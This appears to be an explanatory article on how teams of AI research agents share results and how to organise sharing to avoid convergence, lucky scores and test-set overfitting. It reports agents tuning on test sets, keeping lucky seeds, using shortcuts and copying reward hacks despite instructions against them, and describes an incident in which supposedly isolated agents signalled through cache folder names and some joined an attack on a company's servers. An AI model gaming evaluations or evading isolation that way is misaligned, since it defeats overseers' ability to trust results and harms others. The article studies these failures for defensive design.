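The best evidence that AutoScientists kept pursuing a range of ideas comes from a second stage of the language model task. Gao and colleagues gave a new team and a single agent the same improved program, which scored 0.9777, and the same list of dead ends. In 93 experiments, the team accepted seven changes to its record and reached 0.9730. One only corrected the starting program's score for noise, but the other six changed quite different parts of the program. The single agent found no improvement in 100 attempts. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the first change the team found.

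Comparing a team with a single agent doesn't rule out that several isolated agents would have found some of the same changes. Separate teams can arrive at the same ideas without communicating. When Gao and colleagues ran three teams on a program that predicts the effects of protein mutations, all three gave the program predictions from more models as inputs and transformed its target measurements. Three single-agent runs found the first change but not the second. Both changes improved the program, so the teams seem to have converged on them for good reason, perhaps helped by every agent running on the same model.

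### Covering more ground in a search for software flaws

In most of these studies, agents tried to improve one score. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities is better understood as a study of coverage, because each flaw is a separate discovery and the agents aimed to find as many as possible. The 45 agents had identical prompts, a forum and 15 open-source projects to search. They reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new.

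The team found 266 flaws, including 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found. It missed the other nine despite its larger budget and wider scope. About half of the flaws the team found were in code outside the areas the independent agents had to search.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws both groups missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. In the areas that both groups searched, the team found roughly 133 flaws and the other group found 21, with 12 in common, so the estimated total is 133 × 21 / 12, or about 230. Together, the two groups found about 142 of them. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the searches were independent. Copies of one model will tend to notice the same obvious flaws, so the true number is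 probably higher.

Anthropic reports that the team's agents built their own tools and learned to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. They had good reason to specialize, because under the rules a second report of the same flaw earned nothing. Kitcher's chemists similarly gain little by joining a method that many others already use. Agents that all improve one program have no such incentive to specialize, because copying the leader usually raises their own score.

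### Building on a public record

The last two systems let agents build on results over a longer period, but neither measures the variety of the agents' ideas. In AgentRxiv, automated laboratories upload finished papers to a common server, where others can read them immediately. A laboratory reads five of these papers and five by human researchers before planning its next project. The server ranks papers by how similar their text is to the laboratory's query. This is efficient, but it could keep a laboratory close to the ideas it already has.

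Schmidgall and Moor found that three laboratories working in parallel progressed faster than isolated ones but used more computing power. The parallel laboratories' best method raised accuracy from 70.2% to about 79.8%, a relative gain of 13.7%, while one laboratory reading its own papers reached 78.2%. The gap between the two setups is eight problems on a 500-problem test, so it is only weak evidence that several laboratories find better methods than one.

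EinsteinArena, the open mathematics platform described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, is closer to a real research community. Anybody can register an agent, so the participants can differ in model, tools and instructions. The platform opened in March 2026, and by May agents had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems.

The best-documented case is the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 593 spheres. Agents on the platform tried to fit 594, and their score was the total overlap between spheres. For a long time, several agents made small improvements to one arrangement whose overlap stayed near 0.156. Then an agent posted a very different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Others adopted it, kept the same pairs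 of spheres in contact and reduced the overlap until one agent eliminated it. The platform's organizers then had agents extend the result to 604 spheres.

The agents therefore converged twice, first on an arrangement that was only a local optimum and then on one that solved the problem. Both times, the leaderboard showed a similar series of small improvements to a shared solution, so nobody could tell from the scores that the first arrangement was a local optimum until somebody tried something else. This history is partly a reconstruction, because the researchers inferred which solutions descended from which by measuring how similar they were.

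Some of the platform's rules could encourage agents to make small improvements to the leading solution. The public ranking rewards quick gains, and the organizers worry that it may draw agents away from promising directions that take longer to pay off. The database also discards any submission that does not improve the agent's own best score. However, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum margin to take first place, which makes tiny changes less rewarding.

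The platform had no group of isolated agents for comparison, so it's impossible to tell from the records how much the public discussion contributed. Sharing on the platform was not the only way to make progress. On the Erdős overlap problem, where lower values are better, agents on EinsteinArena improved the record from 0.380876 to 0.380871, and a separate system called SimpleTES later reached 0.380868.

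## Lucky scores and grader exploits on a shared record

Agents on EinsteinArena get exact scores because spheres either overlap or don't, but most research agents work with noisier evaluators. In the four-agent example, rerunning one program could move its accuracy by about a point either way, so a leaderboard would rank programs partly by luck. A team that copies the top program is therefore relying on a score that is probably too high.

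### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a team tests 40 ideas for improving the classifier, and none of them has any effect. Each measured gain is then noise, which follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 40 gains is 2.2 points on average, and there is a 60% chance that at least one idea appears to gain more than two points.

A new training run scored on new examples removes this bias. The winner's luck doesn't carry over, so its second score shows a gain of zero on average and has only a 2.3% chance of showing a gain of more than two points. The winner's first score was measured as carefully as the other 39, and the bias comes from using that score both to pick the winner and to report how good it is.

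Real ideas differ in quality, so the winner usually owes something to merit as well. If the true gains also follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation *t*, and the noise has standard deviation *s*, the winner's expected true gain is

apparent gain × *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

When both are one point, half of the apparent gain is luck:

| Ideas tested | Best apparent gain if all are useless | Best apparent gain if true gains vary by a point | True gain of that winner |
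|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Testing more ideas still finds better ones, but the overstatement grows too.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their August study of teams that reduced bad behavior in small models. They call each team's top score "biased upwards" because it is the best of about 150. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten kinds of bad behavior, so the gains were real, even if the leaderboard exaggerated their size.

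### When teammates build on a lucky winner

In AutoScientists, all agents build on the current best program, the champion. A program that becomes champion through a lucky score distorts every later comparison. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution". Suppose a useless change becomes champion with a score 2.2 points too high. An idea that truly adds one point would beat that score in a single run 12% of the time. If an agent first reran the champion and compared the idea against the new score, the idea would pass 76% of the time.

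The highest score can keep rising even when the program is no better than the original. If the agents test 40 useless variants of the winner, and then 40 more, the highest score climbs on average from 2.2 points above the start to 2.4 and then 2.6.

In Zollman's simulations, early bad luck could lead agents to abandon a good direction, and then nobody tested it again. A lucky high score attracts more tests, which should expose the luck because most variants of that entry will score lower. But agents won't notice those lower scores if the forum shows only the highest ones.

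Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often a system accepts changes that don't help. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. The system kept the best-scoring change if it beat the current program on a fixed set of 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, it accepted 75 changes that gave no improvement on 50,000 separate examples, nearly 20% of all the changes it accepted. With 10,000 test examples, it still accepted 71 such changes.

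The useless changes did little damage to the final programs, which were 7.04 percentage points more accurate than the starting program. A much stricter rule that accepted no useless changes produced a gain of 7.02 points. Useless changes may matter more on a forum, where teammates also treat each accepted change as evidence about which directions work. Sun and colleagues used a single proposer, so their experiment can't measure that effect.

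### Confirming small gains with a second seed

AutoScientists reruns doubtful winners before promoting them. The rule depends on σ, the standard deviation of a program's score across random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in training:

- If a new program beats the champion by more than 2σ, it becomes champion immediately.
- If it wins by 2σ or less, an agent reruns it with a second seed, and both runs must beat the champion.
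- If it doesn't win, the agent discards it.

The system estimates σ from these reruns. Once three programs have two scores each, it squares the difference within each pair, adds up the squares, divides by twice the number of pairs and takes the square root. Comparing each program only with itself keeps real differences between programs out of the estimate. The system uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, and stops updating σ after five.

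On the language model task, Gao and colleagues separately estimated σ at about 0.0007 bits per byte by rerunning five configurations. The full system's improvement in its main run was almost 30 times as large, so lucky seeds can't explain it. In the second stage, seven accepted changes to the record lowered the score by 0.0047, an average of about 0.0007, or one σ, per change. The total is well beyond the noise, but any one of the seven could be a fluke.

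The second-seed rule still lets many useless changes through. If the champion's recorded score is accurate, a useless change beats it in a single run half the time and passes the rule 26% of the time. The 2σ threshold also doesn't adjust for how many ideas the team has tried. If the team tries 40 useless ideas, there is a 60% chance that at least one clears the threshold and becomes champion without a rerun.

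Requiring challengers to win twice also makes a champion with a lucky score harder to replace. If the champion's recorded score is 2.2σ too high, a change that truly adds 1σ wins both runs less than 2% of the time. The team therefore needs to rerun the champion as well as its challengers.

### How a team can overfit a shared test set

A second seed doesn't help with luck in the test set itself. If every run uses the same test examples, a program may suit those examples without being better in general. Every score also gives agents a little information about the hidden answers, and they can combine the information from many scores.

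*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go with submissions that contain no knowledge. If someone submits many sets of random guesses to a test with yes-or-no answers, some will score slightly above 50% by chance. A majority vote among those sets combines their small advantages into a higher score. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) used a version of this method on a test with 1,000 answers and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. On new questions, the combined guesses would still be right only half the time.

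A forum lets a team overfit sooner than any one agent could. Nine agents that post all their scores need only about 110 submissions each to reach the same total. They can do this without intending to, because keeping whatever scored well and combining it with what their teammates kept is a slower version of the same procedure.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed limiting what the evaluator reveals. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It also rounds scores to a multiple of the margin. If the best score is 73.5 and the margin is 0.5, submissions that score 60.0 and 73.9 both get back 73.5, and one that scores 74.2 gets back 74.0.

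This works because records are rare. Among 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight set a new record on average, even without a margin, and agents learn very little from the rest. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error grows no faster than

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only about a quarter. When Blum and Hardt tried the random-guess strategy on 4,000 test labels, an ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the result, while the Ladder overstated it slightly.

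The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. Zheng extended it to participants with *M* accounts and found that the limit on the error grows with the cube root of *M*. If nine agents have separate accounts and share their scores, the limit roughly doubles, and restoring the original limit would take nine times as many test examples. An evaluator can avoid this by treating the whole team as one participant. Zheng also found that participants can game a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically.

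#### How much overfitting happens in practice

Ordinary research seems to overfit much less than these worst cases suggest. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. Some agents saw full scores, while others learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well or better. This suggests that a team could hide most of its scores from its agents with little loss in performance, at least on familiar machine learning tasks.

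Bertran and colleagues think ordinary research overfits so little because good methods can be described briefly. One agent developed a language model training recipe that differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. Another agent matched the recipe's performance from a 16-token summary, without seeing the first agent's code or test data. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

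Overfitting became common when the researchers gave agents the test data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen. How much a team overfits therefore depends heavily on what its agents can access and what they are told to optimize.

Sun and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold even for badly behaved proposers. Their system also returns only a decision to accept or reject, and it requires stronger evidence as the number of possible sequences of earlier decisions grows. With eight proposals per round, there are 2,304 ways to accept two changes over nine rounds. This rule accepted no useless changes in 30 runs. It accepted about three changes per run, compared with 13 under the simpler rule, so it missed many small steps, but its final accuracy was no lower.

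### Why exploits travel by the same route

An exploit spreads easily on a forum because it scores high, often takes less work than an honest solution, and can come as code that runs the first time a teammate tries it. Unlike a lucky score, an exploit's score will usually hold up when an agent repeats the run with a second seed.

The April study by Wen and colleagues, in which nine agents trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, found both problems. On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found patterns in the data that predicted the right answers without the weak model's labels or the strong model's abilities. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. In an extreme case, an agent used the model from the best seed to train the next generation, then picked the best seed again.

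With unlimited submissions, the agents were in effect tuning on the test set. A limit helped only when it was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and resumed the same behavior. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers fixed the old ones.

These reports do not show whether agents learned the tricks from the forum or found them separately. Copies of one model working with the same data could easily find the same trick on their own. Checking which posts and code each agent had read before it first used a trick would be one way to tell.

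#### Testing methods on new data

Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods, both developed on chat preferences, on mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse there.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the trial gives no evidence that the method works at that scale. It also doesn't prove that the original score of 0.78 was a fluke. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple format.

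The type of new data matters. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder or differently sourced questions for each task, and the shortcuts on mathematics and coding still worked on them. The three problems therefore need different checks:

| Check | Lucky seed | Overfitting to test examples | Shortcut in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a new seed, same test | Usually exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
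| Retrain and use new examples of the same task | Usually exposes it | Usually exposes it | Can miss it |
| Retrain and test on a different task | Usually exposes it | Usually exposes it | Often exposes it |

The last check can also reject a method that is sound but narrow, as the failure on coding shows. Chen and colleagues had their agents optimize three to five benchmarks at once, with a combined score that fell to zero if performance on any of them did not improve. When they used only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalize.

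### Whether agents copy exploits from one another

Experiments that control what agents see give clearer evidence of copying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that adding one accepted exploit to a shared record raised the share of agents using an exploit from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that exploits can pass between agents through shared code and memory, at rates from almost zero to about 85% depending on the model and setup.

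Vaid planted the first exploit in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents can usually score well honestly on real evaluators, so they may copy exploits less often there. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the exploit in these experiments.

Agents also found exploits on their own. In one of Vaid's experiments, a third of the agents used one in the first round, when the record was still empty. Their instructions forbade it but also mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents on the same team can therefore discover exploits separately as well as copy them from each other.

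### Can teammates catch bad results?

A shared record also gives other agents a chance to catch a lucky score or a hidden exploit, because they can read the code and rerun it. An isolated agent has nobody to question its results. If the forum lists all 40 attempts, a reader can also see that a two-point gain for the best one is little evidence of a real improvement.

Some evidence suggests that agents can report exploits and that warnings can reduce their use. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted exploit, it reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases. In another experiment, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the share of agents using an exploit from 64% to 21%. In networks of 256 agents, warnings kept the share at 12% on the first problem, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

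After reading the warning, 82% of agents still used an exploit if the record had already labeled it as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Detecting exploits did not stop them from spreading either. A reviewing agent rejected all but one of 172 exploits, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them on the record used an exploit. A rejected entry still shows a method that passes the test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected entries would help.

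Hu and colleagues found that code review let fewer exploits through, but separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions. A team that reviews everything strictly might therefore lose some of the unusual methods it needs.

Reruns by teammates can expose flukes if the team averages the scores rather than keeping the highest. Averaging five runs cuts the noise to less than half that of a single run, whereas keeping the highest of five raises the score by 1.2 standard deviations on average without any improvement in the method. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

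Chen and colleagues found these cases with a separate monitor that could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Teammates who see only a post and its code would have less evidence. Anthropic warns that even the monitor may miss cheating by future models that don't reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

Bertran and colleagues tested a check that a teammate could run without judging anyone's motives. A fresh agent gets a short description of the method and the training data, but no code and no access to the test set, and tries to reproduce the result. The check identified every checkpoint that had exploited the test set and wrongly flagged 9% of those that had not. It would probably not catch the kind of shortcut Wen and colleagues' agents found, because a shortcut can be easy to describe and still work on new examples of the same task.

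## Ways to organise sharing that keep lines of inquiry independent

The reproduction check that Bertran and colleagues tested requires an agent that knows almost nothing about how the original result was produced. Such an agent is hard to find on an open forum after the first few hours. Developers can keep some agents independent by limiting when they share, whom they share with, what they post or who is on the team. Each limit also withholds something useful from somebody, so developers need to weigh that loss against the benefit of independence.

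### Sharing at intervals

The simplest way to limit sharing is to delay it. Agents work alone for a set time, read what the others have found, and then work alone again.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments with people. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds per map. Members of some groups saw each other's routes in every round, some in every third round and some never. In a second set of trials, participants could also reload their own best route with one click.

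| Contact | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route | Found it when they could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

Without the reload button, groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and about as often as isolated groups. Their average route was also much better than that of isolated groups. On the study's logarithmic scale, occasional contact improved the average by 0.351, which is 78% of the 0.449 improvement from constant contact, and the difference could be due to chance.

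People who spent time apart found different routes, so they had more to learn from each other when they met. Even the person with the best route benefited, because worse routes often contained correct stretches that the best one lacked. Similarly, an agent whose data-filtering method has the highest score might take a useful learning rate from a lower-scoring self-training program.

The results in the last column make this harder to apply to AI agents. With the reload button, people tried 20% to 30% fewer routes, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. Research agents similarly save their best program and nearly always start the next experiment from it, so spacing out the releases may achieve little unless agents also start some experiments from something other than their best program.

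Park and colleagues' model of stepwise progress gives a rough idea of what a delay costs. Suppose each of five agents needs an hour on average to find the next improvement, and at each release everyone moves to the furthest point that anyone has reached:

| How the five agents share | Improvements per hour |
|---|---|
| Immediately, while searching in five directions | 5.0 |
| Once an hour, in five directions | 2.2 |
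| Every three hours, in five directions | 1.7 |
| Immediately, but crowded into two directions | 2.0 |
| Immediately, but crowded into one direction | 1.0 |

In this model, hourly releases are worthwhile only if immediate sharing would narrow the team to two directions or fewer. The delay wastes work because several agents find the same improvement separately while they wait.

### Separate populations with limited migration

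Another option is to let agents share work freely within small groups but rarely between them, much as in the sparse networks in Zollman's simulations. In evolutionary search, which improves programs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, these groups are called islands.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses them:

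1. The system creates several islands and puts a copy of the same simple program on each.
2. It picks an island at random, then picks two of that island's programs, favoring high scores and short code.
3. A language model reads both programs and writes a new one. The evaluator scores it, and the system stores it on the same island if it runs correctly.
4. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program and deletes everything on the worst half.
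5. Each empty island restarts with a single program, the best one from a randomly chosen survivor.

An island stuck at a local optimum is soon reset, while better islands run longer. Islands exchange programs only through the copying in the last step, but repeated copying reduces the number of original lines. With ten islands, at most five original lines survive the first reset, and an average of 3.6 would survive the second if chance alone decided which islands were reset. The method therefore slows convergence but doesn't prevent it.

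FunSearch's best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding it at least once, so separate runs were still necessary even with islands within each run.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch's successor can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. AlphaEvolve also draws on the island method, but its developers gave few details of how, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). The open-source version, OpenEvolve, normally keeps a new program on its parent's island. Under a typical migration rule described in *RankEvolve* (2026), the top programs on each island move to the neighboring islands at regular intervals,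 and each program can move only once.

Many of these systems also use MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. An unusual program with a mediocre score can be kept because it is compared only with similar programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that its system needed this method to beat AlphaEvolve's results.

#### How much separation helps

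*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) replaced the islands in its system with one large population, and performance fell more than after any other change it tested. The search had collapsed toward a few dominant kinds of solution.

Stricter separation is not necessarily better, though. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied how often a system drew on several islands instead of one when it chose programs to combine. Results improved steadily as the share of choices that drew on several islands rose from zero to half, the highest value tested. Both findings make sense if islands help mainly by producing different material to combine later. But these systems used language models to write code from selected examples, and agents that discuss their reasons might behave differently.

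Islands also repeat one another's early work, and each reset discards work. Wen and colleagues' objection applies here too, because selection by score ignores why an idea failed. They add that as models improve, agents will get better at diagnosing failures, but a fixed selection rule will stay the same.

Agents may be able to share work and still keep their lines of inquiry independent. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave each of three islands its own agent, which keeps its memory throughout the search and can run its own experiments between official evaluations. The agent occasionally sees the best programs from neighboring islands and decides whether to use them. Disabling only the experiments made the programs worse on two design tasks with all three models tested, so being able to investigate a program is useful even in a search that selects by score. However, Peng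 and colleagues did not test the system without islands or migration, and the islands were not very separate because agents could open any program in the archive.

### One agent that sees everything

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) gives the full record of attempts to only one agent, the Shepherd, which reads a summary and a score for each. The search agents see only the program they start from and notes on the attempts that led to it. Virk and colleagues chose this design because they think agents with a shared memory abandon their own directions as soon as one of them finds a stronger solution.

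For each new search agent, the Shepherd picks a starting program, which can be the original or any earlier attempt, because every attempt stays on its own Git branch. It also decides whether the agent starts with no memory or inherits the conversation that produced the program it continues. It then writes a short prompt, which can list ideas that others have tried but should not tell the agent what to do.

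The comparison system was CORAL, in which four agents share a memory through common files. With a budget of $50 per task, SwarmResearch scored higher on ten of 15 optimization tasks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Some of the differences were tiny, and each system had only one run per task. SwarmResearch's typical attempt changed 3.2 times as many lines of code as CORAL's, which suggests bolder experiments, although longer edits don't always contain new ideas.

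In one run, where the task was to make a language model generate text faster, the most valuable change came from a fresh start. After many attempts to refine other approaches, the 23rd search agent went back to the original program and had it process several texts at once. The run's final program was 4.58 times as fast as plain generation, compared with 2.26 times for CORAL's. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 60.6% with the run's program and to 58.4% with CORAL's.

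Virk and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the coordinating agent could only choose which earlier program each of 60 attempts would build on. The search agents couldn't see each other's work. On four of five tasks, this team beat the best of five fixed-size teams whose members could all read a shared history. However, the coordinator ran on a stronger model than the search agents, so its better judgment could explain the result. Isolating the effect of limiting what agents read would require a comparison in which the same search agents could see everything.

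The coordinator, called the Shepherd, added only 7.7% to the output tokens in that test. The bigger drawback is that the whole team depends on one agent's judgment. Without detailed instructions, the Shepherd eventually put every search agent on the leading approach and told them which ideas to try. Better prompts reduced this but didn't eliminate it. The Shepherd also doesn't reliably catch flukes. One search agent reported a gain from an unusual way of accepting draft words, and the gain vanished when the researchers ran more random seeds.

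### What agents post

Ann and colleagues suggest that agents could share scores, descriptions of methods or causes of failure instead of full solutions. They did not compare these options, and the other evidence is indirect:

| What agents post | Benefit to readers | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | They can build on the work at once | They copy bugs and exploits too | Tested against no sharing, with mixed results |
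| Scores only | They know how well others are doing | They join the leader without knowing why it leads | Untested against full solutions |
| Methods in words | They can rebuild the idea in their own way | They may still crowd into one direction | Untested against full solutions |
| Failures and their causes | They avoid repeating them | They may drop a good idea after bad luck | Untested on its own |

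Withholding code may prevent less convergence than expected. One of Bertran and colleagues' agents matched a whole training recipe from a 16-token summary, and a sentence about deleting implausible labels would be enough to lead a team to try data filtering. However, rebuilding a method from a description avoids copying hidden bugs from the original code, so it provides better evidence than a rerun, although it takes longer.

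Failures are probably the safest thing to share early, since they push agents toward different approaches. A post about a failure should state how many runs it is based on, or one unlucky result could put the whole team off a good direction.

Ann and colleagues recommend a workflow in which agents from two or three model families propose solutions separately, a program picks the best, and a stricter evaluator that the agents have never used checks the winner. The agents criticize and revise one another's work only if faults are easy to find. This workflow takes little compute, but the agents can't build on each other's partial progress, so it suits short tasks better than long ones.

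### Telling agents to resist their peers

A developer could leave the forum open and tell agents not to follow the majority. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the downside of this approach in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each of 23 open models answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer.

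*Resistance* is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong. *Receptivity* is how often it switches to the right answer when it was wrong and its peers are right. Without any special instructions, four wrong peers reversed 22.8% of right answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 71.0% on a test of obscure facts. The table gives the changes on MMLU in percentage points:

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
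|---|---|---|
| Add a peer who gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Give the model a more confident persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Tell it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Ask it to reflect before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Have it reason step by step, on questions it can work out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Have it reason step by step, on questions of recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

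Whether the trade is worth making depends on who is usually right. Consider only the cases where an agent disagrees with its peers and one side is right. If the agent is right in a fraction *w* of them, asking it to reflect changes the share of right answers by

7.9*w* − 15.3(1 − *w*)

points. This is positive only if *w* is above 66%. Among equally good agents that have each looked at the evidence, a lone dissenter will usually be wrong, so the instruction would do harm. In an information cascade, the majority's agreement is worth much less, and the instruction could help. The agent can't easily tell which situation it is in.

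Reasoning improved both only where it gave the models reliable evidence that did not come from their peers. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools, which research agents already have, to help more than reasoning, but they haven't tested this. The peers in this study were scripted, and each model answered only once after seeing them, so the break-even point will differ on a real forum.

### Communication without instructions

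All of these designs assume that agents share only when the developer intends them to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 13 models. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, with only eight test queries per function. The prompt mentioned a message board but did not tell the agents to use it or reveal that other agents existed.

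GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run, and agents using Google's Argon 4 about 29. Argon's average score rose from 0.629 out of 1 without the message board to 0.943 with it. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10, while the other models gained little or nothing. The models that changed their behavior with the task posted more when agents had more functions in common, and least when agents had the most queries of their own.

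Some agents communicated even without a board. The researchers left a note from an invented agent in a shared folder that the instructions never mentioned, and frontier agents used the folder to exchange information. Eichhorn and colleagues also describe an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents started by using folder names in a software cache as messages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

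A developer who wants agents to work independently therefore has to block every shared place the agents can write to, including caches, and check the logs afterward. Leaving communication out of the instructions isn't enough. Agents may also not use a forum they are given. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing on the board, so a team of these models might work almost independently even with a forum.

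### Who is on the team

Developers can also vary the team by assigning agents different directions or using a mix of models, though both kinds of variety can fade once agents read each other's work. Variety lasts longer if some agents don't read the forum at all. In O'Brien and colleagues' simulations, communities did well when only half of the researchers had personalized AI, probably because the other half kept exploring.

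Such a minority needs real evidence to be useful. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU when all their peers were wrong, and 15.3% when one peer had the right answer. A peer who gave a different wrong answer helped much less. Appointing an agent to argue against the majority is therefore probably less useful than giving it the time and computing power to test something else. The drawback is that the agent and the rest of the team learn of each other's discoveries late.

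### A schedule for nine agents

The following plan combines these ideas for nine agents that have 48 hours to improve the image classifier from the earlier example. A training run takes 15 minutes, and a program's score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of one point. Six agents are searchers, one is a replicator and two are held in reserve.

| Hours | Six searchers | Replicator | Two reserved agents |
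|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Work alone in six different directions | Works alone in a seventh | Work alone in two more |
| 8–12 | Continue alone | Tests up to three claims | Continue alone |
| 12–36 | Read new findings at hours 12, 20 and 28 | Tests new claims before each release | Continue alone, without reading |
| 36–44 | Share everything, including code, and combine methods | Tests the combinations | Post their results and join the others |
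| 44–48 | Stop | Retrains the best candidates for a final test | Stop |

**Agents start separately.** Each agent gets a broad direction, such as data filtering or self-training, and can't access the others' files. It logs every run, including those that fail. In the original example, agent B gave up on self-training after two experiments. With a separate start, it has time for about 48 runs before it learns that filtering looks promising.

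Under **timed release**, searchers submit their claims four hours before each release. At release, the forum describes each method in words and gives the number of runs, the average score and the spread. It also lists failures, and claims that the replicator could not confirm. Searchers keep their own direction unless they are stuck or a confirmed result clearly beats it.

**Replication.** For each claim, the replicator starts a fresh session with no memory of the forum. It gets the current best program and a short description of the new method, but not the claimed score, the code or the number of agents that have adopted the method, so the method's popularity can't influence it. In four hours it can run the current program four times and test each of three claims four times, for 16 runs in total. It scores the runs on test examples that the searchers can't use.

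A claim passes if its average beats the current program's by more than one point. A useless method passes 8% of the time, and one that adds two points passes 92% of the time. If all three claims are useless, at least one still passes 18% of the time. A method that adds exactly one point fails half the time, so the forum should label failed claims as unconfirmed, not as wrong. The replicator may also misunderstand a description, so the author should get one chance to clarify it.

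Filtering first seemed to add 2.5 points. Suppose the replicator measures a gain of 1.5 points for filtering and 1.2 for self-training. Both pass, and the difference between them is well within the noise. The searchers at hour 12 then have no good reason to abandon self-training, and some may try combining the two.

The two agents in the **reserved minority** keep working in their own directions until hour 36, whatever the others find. If the searchers have converged on a local optimum by then, these agents may have something different to offer, and the team still has eight hours to use it.

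The plan gives up a lot of sharing. A discovery made in the first hour takes 11 hours to reach any other agent, and between hours 12 and 36 only six agents build on one another's findings. If nine agents could share immediately and still search in nine directions, they would progress at least 1.5 times as fast as these six. But if immediate sharing would lead them to crowd into two or three directions, as the undirected team in the study by Wen and colleagues may have done, the plan could easily be faster.

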